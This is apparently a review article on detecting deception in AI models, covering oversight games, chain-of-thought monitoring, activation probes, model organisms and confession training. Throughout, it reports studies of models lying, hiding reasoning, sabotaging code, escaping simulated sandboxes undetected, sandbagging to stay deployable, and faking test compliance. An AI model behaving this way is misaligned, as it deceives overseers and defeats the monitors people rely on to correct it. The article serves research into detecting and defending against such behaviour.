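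The informed player deceived the others in 73% of 392 games. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, and the more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more honest than the smaller ones. The definition of deception is broad and includes keeping silent. Only one game fell into the category for false statements about a room's safety or the player's own knowledge. The two most deceptive Claude models usually suggested that someone else take the death room.

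Honest warnings often failed too. In the 79 games where the informed player was honest, about half of the listeners openly doubted the warning, and 44% of those doubters went into the death room, compared with 21% of the other listeners. More suspicion would have made these listeners worse off, so a checker's false-alarm rate matters as well as its miss rate.

Casey and colleagues then changed one thing by telling all the players that one of them knew where the death room was. Six of the eight models became much more honest. In games with an honest informed player, the share in which anyone entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4%. The listeners were the same models as before, so they probably failed earlier because they didn't know anyone had the information, not because they couldn't judge a warning. But the models that kept deceiving lied more openly. False statements were the main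 form of deception in 42 games, and in nearly all of these the informed player denied knowing anything.

### Whether good liars are good lie detectors

The optimists' argument resembles the saying that it takes a thief to catch a thief, and there is some evidence for it in people. In *Deceptively simple*, Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) reviewed an experiment they had published a year earlier. In a competitive task, participants told each other truths and lies and judged whether others were lying. The better liars were also better at detecting lies, and neither skill seemed to depend on IQ or emotional intelligence.

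*Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* (2015) used the same task in a second experiment and found the link again. Two earlier studies by other researchers had found no significant link, although one came close. The participants in those studies hadn't interacted with each other, which may explain the difference.

The second experiment also suggests how the link might work. People took longer to answer when lying, listeners treated the delay as a clue, and good liars delayed less. A model reading a finished report or a piece of code usually has no such clue, so the link may not carry over to models.

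Being better than other people at detecting lies is also a low standard, because untrained people seldom do much better than chance. *How private is private information?* reviews studies of this ability, and only a small minority found that untrained people beat chance by at least 10 percentage points. The correlation between lying well and detecting lies also doesn't show that people could catch their own best lies if someone else told them.

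*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared lies by people and by GPT-4o directly, by asking GPT-4-Turbo to name the two mafia players in transcripts of Mafia games. GPT-4-Turbo named at least one correctly in 52% of the games played by GPT-4o and 59% of those played by people, compared with 38% and 40% expected from guessing. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4o lied better than people do. With only 35 games by GPT-4o and 28 by people, the difference could be due to chance, and both models are now old. The transcripts also read very differently, since GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and people's averaged six.

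### Overseeing a stronger model

Developers may also want a trusted older model to check a stronger new one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly this becomes harder as the capability gap between the two models grows. In each of four games, they gave every model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as a deceiver, then compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

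The first game was Mafia, with five villagers and one mafia player. The second was debate, with the judge as overseer. In the third, a model hid a backdoor in a short program and the overseer looked for it. In the fourth, a simulated war game, an AI at a fictional company tried to escape while a monitor tried to stop it. The table shows which side gained more from general ability in each game, and the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the deceiver's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's.

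| Game | Who gained more from general ability | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor in code | deceiver | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | overseer | 9.4% |

By the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of games, and equally rated players each win half. But these odds apply to ratings in the game itself. Two models with equal general ratings may have unequal chances, because some games are easier for the overseer. The 51.7% figure for debate means that the oversight achieved almost nothing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half of the time.

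The percentages are the best results Engels and colleagues calculated for *nested* oversight rather than a single check. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Suppose a game favours overseers so much that an overseer has an even chance against a deceiver 400 points above it in general ability. If general and game ratings rise together, adding an intermediate model halfway gives each of the two steps a 76% chance, and both succeed 58% of the time. If the game favours neither side, each step has a 24% chance, and both succeed 6% of the time, which is worse than the 9% for a single check. Intermediate models therefore help only if overseers already have an advantage.

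When a model checks a copy of itself, the two have the same general ability, so the low percentages don't apply. It is more relevant which side gains more as models improve, and in three of the four games the overseer did. The exception was the backdoor game, where a backdoor had to pass the program's original tests, give a wrong output on an input the deceiver chose, and escape the overseer's notice. Stronger deceivers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to go unnoticed.

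This is some of the better evidence that detection can keep pace, because Engels and colleagues tested many models on both sides. But the backdoors were often obvious to people, and the models, from the time of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, deceived because their prompts told them to. In the simulated escape, another model decided who had won. The estimates also assume that ability in each game keeps rising in a straight line, which nobody has shown for models as capable as today's.

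### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a different kind of weak oversight in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They tested whether a strong model could learn a task from a supervisor that was worse at it, as future models might have to learn from people. They trained a small model on correct answers, and it then labeled new questions with some errors. They trained a large model on those labels and compared this large model with a similar one trained on the correct answers.

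Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 72% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the PGR is 60%. A student that copied all of its supervisor's errors would have a PGR of zero.

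Models trained on labels from weaker models usually did better than the weaker models. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, roughly matched GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training also encouraged it to keep its own confident answers where the labels disagreed. When it had to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer, it recovered much less of the gap between the weaker model's performance and what it could achieve with correct labels. Burns and colleagues attributed the successes to knowledge the large model already had, which the labels only had to bring out.

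A high PGR doesn't mean the supervisor can catch the student lying. The supervisor labels questions beforehand and never examines the student's answers. Suppose that, on 100 questions, the student corrects 20 of the supervisor's errors and makes 8 errors where the supervisor was right, which raises accuracy from 60% to 72%. If the supervisor compared their answers, it would see that they disagree on those 28 questions, but not which 8 the student got wrong. The researchers could calculate the student's accuracy only because they had the correct answers. A student that wanted to mislead its supervisor could hide false answers among its corrections, though nothing in the original experiment gave it a reason to.

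In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Wenkai Yang and colleagues (2024) trained strong models to be harmless using labels from weaker ones, while also rewarding them for a goal that could conflict with harmlessness, such as helpfulness. The strong models lost some harmlessness as a result, often in cases that they could have judged correctly but the weaker models could not. The problem grew as the difference in ability between the two models increased. Putting a model of intermediate strength between them helped only a little.

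The researchers called this weak-to-strong deception, but the models may not have intended to mislead anyone. Training discourages errors where the supervisor's labels are right, so a model that is also rewarded for something else will tend to make its errors where the labels are wrong or uncertain. The danger to the supervisor is the same either way, because the model behaves well in the cases the supervisor understands and worse in the others.

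## What the checker can see: outputs, written reasoning and internal activity

Even a very capable checker can't find a lie that leaves no trace in what it reads. Suppose training has given one model a hidden goal of inventing academic citations when people ask about AI safety, and has taught it to deny this. A second model never had that training. When a user asks each model whether it invents citations, both deny it in the same words, but only the second is telling the truth.

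A checker that sees only the replies has to give both the same suspicion score because their text is identical, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. More ability wouldn't help, because the replies contain no information about which one is false. The product of the two secret primes is different, since a checker with enough computing power could factor it.

### When the transcript exposes a falsehood

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) studies *knowing falsehoods*, statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. It divides these into two kinds. A *contextual* falsehood contradicts clear evidence earlier in the transcript, as when a coding agent runs its tests, sees three fail and reports that they all passed. An *introspective* falsehood has no such evidence against it, so identifying it requires knowing something else about the model, such as what it says when it has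 no incentive to lie or what its training taught it.

A checker can detect a contextual falsehood only if it sees the relevant part of the transcript. Developers can give a copy of the model the whole transcript, but that doesn't help with the two identical denials.

Unlike an outside reader, a copy has the author's weights, so if training gave the author a hidden goal, the copy has that goal too. For this to help, the copy would have to know that the same model wrote the denial, recognise the goal in itself and be willing to report it. That is much the same as asking the author directly. If the author is lying because of an instruction in its own conversation, the copy's weights contain nothing about that instruction.

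A checker can also miss a falsehood because it shares weights with the model it checks. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested models developed in China on politically sensitive questions, which such models often answer falsely. They assumed that other models with the same censorship wouldn't flag these answers, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide which ones were false.

### What written reasoning adds

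In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to believe that its user was a woman and to deny this belief. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery, the model used feminine forms. When the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing this, then told the user that it had no information about their gender.

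An honest model could have given the same final answer, but the written reasoning reveals the lie. Because that reasoning is part of the transcript, it turns an introspective falsehood into a contextual one, and a checker that reads it doesn't need special insight into the model that wrote it.

Monitoring written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

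Monitoring a model's written reasoning is fragile because training doesn't normally reward the model for informing a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) points out that training shapes the reasoning to help produce an output that scores well, and a monitor then uses it for a different purpose. Monitoring works only if the model has to write down the incriminating part of its thinking and doesn't leave it out. Recent tests suggest that both conditions hold less reliably than they did a year ago.

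### Reasoning that stays unwritten

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported on December 2 that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In May, after interviewing 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had predicted such a decline in *Loss of Oversight*. The technical report published with AISI's results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some of these properties were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

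A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes the main tests, in which AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best earlier model.

These figures are for mathematics, so they don't measure how elaborate a deception a model could plan silently. But many deceptions need little planning. The agent that sabotaged the login sessions had to choose one line of code and write a misleading test to match, which is probably much less work than a 40-minute competition problem.

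AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble doing it over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without such an instruction.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over their written reasoning, and even less after more training or when they had longer to think. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a later OpenAI study, is less reassuring. It found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase this control. It also found that models that predict text better before their later training (those with lower perplexity) can do more reasoning without writing it down. Some architectural changes have the same effect.

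OpenAI considers unwritten reasoning and control over written reasoning imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but it still expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The perplexity result is the more worrying of the two because the purpose of a model's initial training is to make it better at predicting text. Developers could avoid training on written reasoning that a monitor has scored, but they are unlikely to stop improving their base models.

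*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, a released model, included less incriminating information about its misbehaviour in its reasoning than earlier models did.

Where the reasoning reveals less, a monitor has to rely more on actions. AISI tested a monitor that read only models' actions as they tried to escape simulated sandboxes, which limit what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos refused to try in 64% of the runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The version of Mythos that AISI tested was also a pre-release one with its safeguards turned off. A newer model, which AISI identified only by the code name DERWENT, had a rate of 32%.

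The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI concluded that monitoring is still useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In 96% of the runs in one AISI test, Mythos considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they learned they were being monitored. A monitor's catch rate may therefore differ between tests and ordinary use.

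### Training a model to reason more legibly

Developers could reward models for informative reasoning, but if they reward whatever satisfies a particular monitor, the model may learn to fool that monitor. Anwar and colleagues avoided this by leaving the monitor out of training and rewarding reasoning that helps predict the model's own output.

For each prompt, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. The researchers calculate how probable each output is after its own reasoning, and compare this with its average probability after all the pieces of reasoning for that prompt:

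reward = (1 / length of output) × [log P(output | its own reasoning) − log (average P(output | each reasoning))]

Suppose a model writes four pieces of reasoning. One output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three, for an average of 0.275. Before the adjustment for length, the reward is log(0.8/0.275), about 1.07. If the reasoning were empty phrases that could precede any answer, the output would be equally probable after all four and the reward would be zero. The training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, so that it doesn't invent a private code.

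In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a small model that wrote code. They had already trained it to pass the tests it could see, often with code that failed hidden tests, and to conceal this in its reasoning. The table shows how the new training changed the model's behaviour and a monitor's results.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating solutions that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
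| Other solutions that the monitor flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |

The share of all solutions that cheated and got past the monitor therefore fell from about 85% to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats.

The researchers also tried to repair a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. Training it to keep its reasoning short had made the reasoning less complete and harder to follow. On difficult science questions, the method recovered 56% of what the model had lost while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

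These are useful gains, but a checker can predict an output from written reasoning without learning the motive for it. If an agent knows that the clock counts in seconds but writes "store the expiry time in milliseconds", the checker can easily predict the next line of code, but can't tell from that sentence that the agent knows the unit is wrong.

### How an activation probe works

A model's internal activity can contain information that the model never writes down. As a model reads or writes, each of its layers represents each *token* (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. An activation probe uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the model is stating a falsehood.

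To train a probe, researchers collect transcripts that they have labelled as honest or false, run the model on them and record its activity. In the simplest kind, a *linear* probe, a standard statistical method finds a weight for each number so that the following score is high for the false transcripts and low for the honest ones:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of numbers, w is the list of weights, w·h is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. Training the probe doesn't change the model, and using it takes little extra computation because the model computes the numbers anyway. Developers then choose a threshold, often one at which the probe flags about 1% of ordinary text that they assume is honest.

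The probe's position in the text also matters. Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question after the model's answer, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and supply the reply themselves. They score the model's activity once with "Yes" and once with "No", and use the difference between the scores. This removes much of the activity that depends on the topic rather than on whether the reply is true.

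The added question also helps when an agent deceives without saying anything false, for example by secretly copying a file and not mentioning it. A falsehood detector has nothing to detect in that case, so the researchers ask whether the agent did anything the user hadn't asked for and supply the answer "No". That answer is false, and they can use the probe to check for signs that the model represents it as false.

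### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Cooney and colleagues compared two probes with a judge and a question-based detector. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the model's answer and written reasoning. The question-based detector asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its answer and used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" to estimate whether it had just lied.

The first test used lies that models told on instruction. Each model received trivia questions it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, now with a prompt encouraging either honesty or lying. Across 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with correlations ranging from 0.41 to 0.71.

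The second test used 13 *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a hidden flaw or aim so that researchers can test detection methods on them. Together they had seven kinds of hidden behaviour, including inventing citations, promoting themselves and deliberately doing badly at mathematics questions in English. Each denied its behaviour when asked. The table shows median results. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing scores 0.50.

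| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lies on instruction | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false facts | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the question "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the selection of examples favoured it. To make sure that the models held their hidden beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded any conversation in which the reasoning contained no clear sign of the belief. A reader of the reasoning therefore had a good chance of catching each remaining lie. The score doesn't measure how well the judge would do against a model whose reasoning didn't reveal its hidden belief.

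Part of the probes' poor performance came from their thresholds. The first probe's AUROC of 0.75 means it usually scored lies above honest answers, even though its balanced accuracy was close to chance. This can happen if the threshold is too high. A probe that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, however well it ranks them.

An earlier study reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate. That figure fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how the study's code set the threshold.

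To see whether the training caused the drop, they also prompted ordinary models to behave like the ones with a secret belief about the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on these, so training the lie into the model probably did make it harder for that probe to detect. The other two detectors did badly even on the prompted models, which suggests they couldn't detect this kind of lie regardless of training.

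Cooney and colleagues concluded that lie detectors may be useful as one sign among several, but that current methods are far from being able to support a statement such as "this model has no hidden goal, with 95% confidence".

### Better probes for the same models

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of the same model organisms. Their probes had an AUROC above 0.90 on four of them, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret belief about the user's gender. The probes clearly failed only on the model that deliberately did badly at mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.63.

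Another version of the experiment used two identical denials, one from a model that had the hidden goal and one from a model that didn't. With the written reasoning removed, someone reading the text could have done no better than chance (50%) at telling the true denials from the false ones. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials.

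A 3% false-alarm rate is still high for routine monitoring. In the earlier example, with 100 deceptive actions among 100,000, the checker would raise 2,997 false alarms and catch 94 of the deceptive actions.

Cooney and colleagues trained their "did you lie?" probe on questions about which country a city is in. Hollinsworth and colleagues used much more varied training data, with 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, including deception games, disreputable characters and agents that misreported what their tools had done. In many transcripts, the assistant gives a true or false answer and then says, truthfully or falsely, whether that answer was accurate. All four combinations occur, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting an earlier lie.

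Nearly all of the probes' training examples were contextual falsehoods or false statements about well-known facts. Such examples are easy to label, and researchers can reuse them for any model. The probes usually detected introspective falsehoods too, even though these were unlike anything in their training.

The new probes also combine six layers, whereas Cooney and colleagues' probes each read one. Two of the four new designs read every token of the last question and answer. The most flexible design is a small neural network that detects patterns across tokens and then across layers.

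The amount of training data may have mattered more than the design. On tests of sabotage by agents, accuracy kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 examples to about 153,000. On most of the larger models, the four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where the designs that read many tokens reached 0.98 and the simplest one reached 0.89.

### A probe against a model that monitors itself

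The sabotage tests also allow a direct comparison between probes and self-checking. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, told them to carry out a hidden task as well. One checker was the same model as the agent, and another was Kimi K3. Both read a transcript of the agent's actions that left out its reasoning and original instructions. The probes used the agent's internal activity.

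At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the sabotage than either text monitor. On the agent built on Qwen3.5-397B, one of the probes caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than Kimi K3. The difference in AUROC was much smaller. The best probes reached 98.7% on one set of tasks and 98.0% on the other, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best text monitors. Methods with similar AUROCs can therefore catch very different amounts of sabotage when false alarms have to be rare.

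The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the agent's internal activity could reflect the instruction to carry out the hidden task, which the text monitors never saw. But this advantage can't explain the whole result, because the probe also had to distinguish sabotage from the same agent's earlier, innocent steps, which the researchers counted as honest. The researchers set each detector's 1% threshold on the test data, so developers might not achieve the same catch rate on new tasks. The monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI sell as a service did worse partly because they refused many requests, so the results are weak evidence of how well those models could spot sabotage.

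A monitor that could read the agent's reasoning might have done much better. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not include one because they expect written reasoning to become less useful. If they are right, probes are particularly valuable, since theirs generally worked better on larger models and needed far less compute than a second model.

### Whose belief a probe detects

All of these results depend on labels for what a model believes, and those labels are hard to check. For instance, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably just carrying out a trained response, as Smith and colleagues point out. If a probe fails on that model, the probe may be bad, or there may have been no deception to find.

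Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by labelling falsehoods instead of intentions. Researchers still need to know that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Smith and colleagues found that a prompt can sometimes change what a model seems to believe, so a model that contradicts its earlier answer after such a prompt may have believed each answer when it gave it.

Checking a model's belief is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To show that a test contains a real lie, researchers must first detect the lie in some other way, so their tests can include only lies that somebody already knows how to detect. A detector's record on these tests is weak evidence of how well it would catch lies that leave no sign anywhere researchers have thought to look.

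The mathematics model shows how hard it can be to settle such a question. Cooney and colleagues found that, on 94% of new mathematics questions, it reasoned about underperforming, which suggests that its hidden aim was well established. Yet Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe could barely distinguish its false denials from honest answers. They argue that the model may not believe it has the aim at the moment when someone asks. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but it attributes the probe's failure to denials being wrongly labelled as lies, and a developer whose probe found no lie in a new model couldn't tell whether that model also had a hidden aim it didn't believe it had when asked.

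Models can also take on characters, or *personas*, with different beliefs. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards renting computing power from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with customers on the free tier. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials when the prompt identified the user as a business customer, but only 2% of the same denials when the prompt identified a free user. The goal was still in the weights, but the persona that answered free users apparently didn't "believe" it had one. Developers who tested this model only as free users could easily conclude that it had no hidden goal.

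von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and an astronomer who believes that the Sun circles the Earth. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants. Many of the probes failed to flag the characters' falsehoods, especially when the researchers placed true and false answers after the same description of the character, so that the description gave nothing away.

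Further tests suggested why. In one, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to compare "(13)", which is right but disobeys the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. Some probes responded more to obedience than to truth. Others responded to how likely the answer was, or to whether it agreed with the character's beliefs. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests, while a new probe, whose training included correct answers that broke instructions, passed all three. More varied training data therefore seems to help here too, but the study didn't test Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes, which came out later.

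A probe that follows a character's beliefs isn't obviously wrong. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so by their definition the flat-earther is lying. The falsehood does the same harm to someone who relies on the answer whether or not it counts as a lie, so developers have good reason to want a probe that flags it.

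### Whether a probe counts as the model catching itself

A probe is a small classifier that people train, not a second copy of the model judging the first one's work. It produces a number without an explanation. But it uses the internal activity of the model it checks, which makes it more like Christiano's supervising head than like a copy that reviews finished code.

The probes' success supports one part of the optimists' argument, that a model stating a falsehood often represents it as false. Others can use that representation to detect the falsehood, but a copy of the model wouldn't necessarily notice it. A copy in a fresh context has its own internal activity, produced by reading the text, and this may not include what the original model knew when writing it. Developers can recover the original activity only by recording it at the time or running the same weights again on the whole original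 conversation.

The model's own answers can carry some of the same information. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models whether they had lied and measured the probability they gave to admitting it, even when they would have gone on to deny it. Across the eight model organisms, this probability separated lies from honest denials about as well as the most flexible probe did (median AUROC 91.3% versus 90.8%), but the best probes did better on the sabotage tests.

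A probe also doesn't need the model's cooperation, whereas a copy used as a checker does and may share the author's hidden aim. The author might still learn to think in ways that a probe doesn't detect, particularly if training rewarded it for low probe scores. Cooney and colleagues didn't train their model organisms to fool the detectors, and they consider doing so an important next test.

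## Whether a model will report its own deception when asked

A developer who suspects an agent of deception can ask whether it deceived anyone, in the same conversation where it did the task. The agent is then checking its own work, and it may know things that a copy in a fresh context couldn't find out.

### What the author still has in its context

The agent that sabotaged the login sessions may still have its plan in context. If so, it doesn't have to find the bug or guess whether it was deliberate, as a fresh copy would.

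The agent may also have access to reasoning that it never wrote down. As a model writes each word, a mechanism called attention lets it use its internal activity from earlier parts of the conversation. Barak, Wu and colleagues expect this to help a model report on its own actions, though they haven't measured how much (*Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, 2026).

But a model that knows about a deception won't necessarily admit it. For example, the models with a secret belief about the user's gender admitted it in their reasoning but denied it in their replies. Self-attribution bias should also make a model judge its own actions leniently in this format. Even an honest model can report only what it is aware of. Cooney and colleagues think developers could probably train a model that has a harmful goal but isn't aware enough of the goal to report it.

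### Whether models have special knowledge of themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on *introspection*, which they defined as knowledge a model gets from its internal states and not from its training data. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its answer would be if it were asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". They then gave it the list in a separate conversation and checked the prediction against its answer.

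Models were poor at predicting their own behaviour until Binder and colleagues trained them on 30,000 examples of it. The training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 32.6% to 49.4%. They then trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of the behaviour of Llama 70B, a generally weaker model. Llama was still 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour. If the examples had been Llama's only source of knowledge about itself, GPT-4o should have done at least as well. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour.

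The models failed when a prediction required reasoning about a long output, such as a story. Many deceptions by agents also span long outputs.

Later studies disagree about how well models can introspect. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two other tests and found that neither establishes introspection. In one, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity, but simple classifiers given only the input text did just as well. In the other, models had to detect tampering with their internal activity, but they couldn't reliably distinguish it from changes to the input. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed.

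*Strangers to Themselves* tested self-knowledge that matters more for safety by asking 12 models how often they would, for example, lie under pressure or abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with their behaviour (0.04). Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well (0.28). For harmful behaviours, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

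These experiments mostly concern what a model would do in a hypothetical situation. Reporting a deception that is already in the conversation should be easier, because the model can look back at what it did. The model's tendency to describe itself too favorably is the more worrying result, because it could also affect reports about past behavior.

### A second answer that earns reward only for honesty

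OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) described a way to give models a reason to tell the truth about themselves. The model first answers the user as usual. A system message, which is an instruction from the developer, then asks it for a *confession*. In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, reports whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

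During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. It checks whether the list is complete, the analysis is accurate and the model has mentioned its uncertainties. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a programming test keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

The reward model can be fooled, and it can't determine for certain whether the answer broke a rule. Barak and colleagues at OpenAI argue that honesty should still earn more reward, because the truth is usually easier to support than a lie. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of earning the reward, while a cheat has a 50% chance. Cheating is then more likely to earn the reward for the answer. In the confession, suppose a false denial also has a 50% chance of fooling the reward model, but an admission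 that points to the cheat has a 90% chance of being accepted. Admitting the cheat is then more likely to earn the reward for the confession, even though the reward model is as easy to fool there as it was in the answer.

The argument depends on the reward model catching enough false denials. If a cheat is hidden well enough that a denial succeeds 95% of the time, the model gets more reward by lying. An admission is easy to check because it points to one fault. But to check "I followed every instruction", the reward model has to search the whole answer, which is as hard as checking the answer in the first place. The incentive to confess is therefore weakest for the deceptions that other checkers are most likely to miss. Training on easier cases may still teach a general habit of honesty that extends to these deceptions, and much of the hope for confessions depends on this.

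### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as scheming, cheating on tests and ignoring instructions. Averaged over these tests, the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess 4.4% of the time.

That figure is a share of all responses, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so it isn't the miss rate, which is the share of violations the model didn't confess. The table shows how much the two can differ.

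| Responses that broke an instruction | Unconfessed violations, as a share of all responses | Unconfessed violations, as a share of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% | 44% |
| 25% | 4.4% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 4.4% | 8.8% |

So a model with a figure of 4.4% could be confessing more than 90% of its violations or only slightly more than half. The figure would also fall if the model misbehaved less often, even if it became no more honest about the remaining misbehaviour.

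Another experiment is better evidence that the incentive works. OpenAI trained the model on writing tasks with strict word counts, such as a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge was a weak model, bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge often believed it. The same judge scored the confessions, so the model could have tried to fool it there too, but its confessions became more accurate during training, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. However, the false labels were very easy to expose once the model had admitted to them, so the result is little evidence about well-hidden faults.

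### Confusion or concealment

OpenAI examined the cases in which the model failed to confess and attributed almost all of them to ambiguous instructions or to the model not realising that it had made a mistake. If that is right, confessions are a poor way to find mistakes but a promising way to find deceptions, since a deceptive model knows what it has done.

However, the tests may not have tempted the model to lie in its confessions, because they encouraged it to misbehave in its answers but gave it no particular reason to hide this afterwards. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and an analysis of its errors at that stage also found no deliberate omissions. So the training may have made the model more thorough without making it more honest.

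In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. The main change was that when the model had misbehaved, it more often said plainly that it had broken a rule instead of saying it was unsure. The exception was a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming, in which the model had read that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. It appeared to confess less often in this test after training, though most of these cases were borderline because the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay under the limit.

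That omission is serious for someone trying to catch deception, because a developer who read such a confession would learn that the answers were wrong but might still think the model was bad at the task.

### Confessions and written reasoning

Barak and colleagues also compared a model's confessions with its written reasoning as evidence for a monitor. In many of their tests, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, but in some the confession helped. They called this a first attempt, and the tests weren't well suited to confessions because many measured whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer, which a model wouldn't necessarily regard as a violation to confess.

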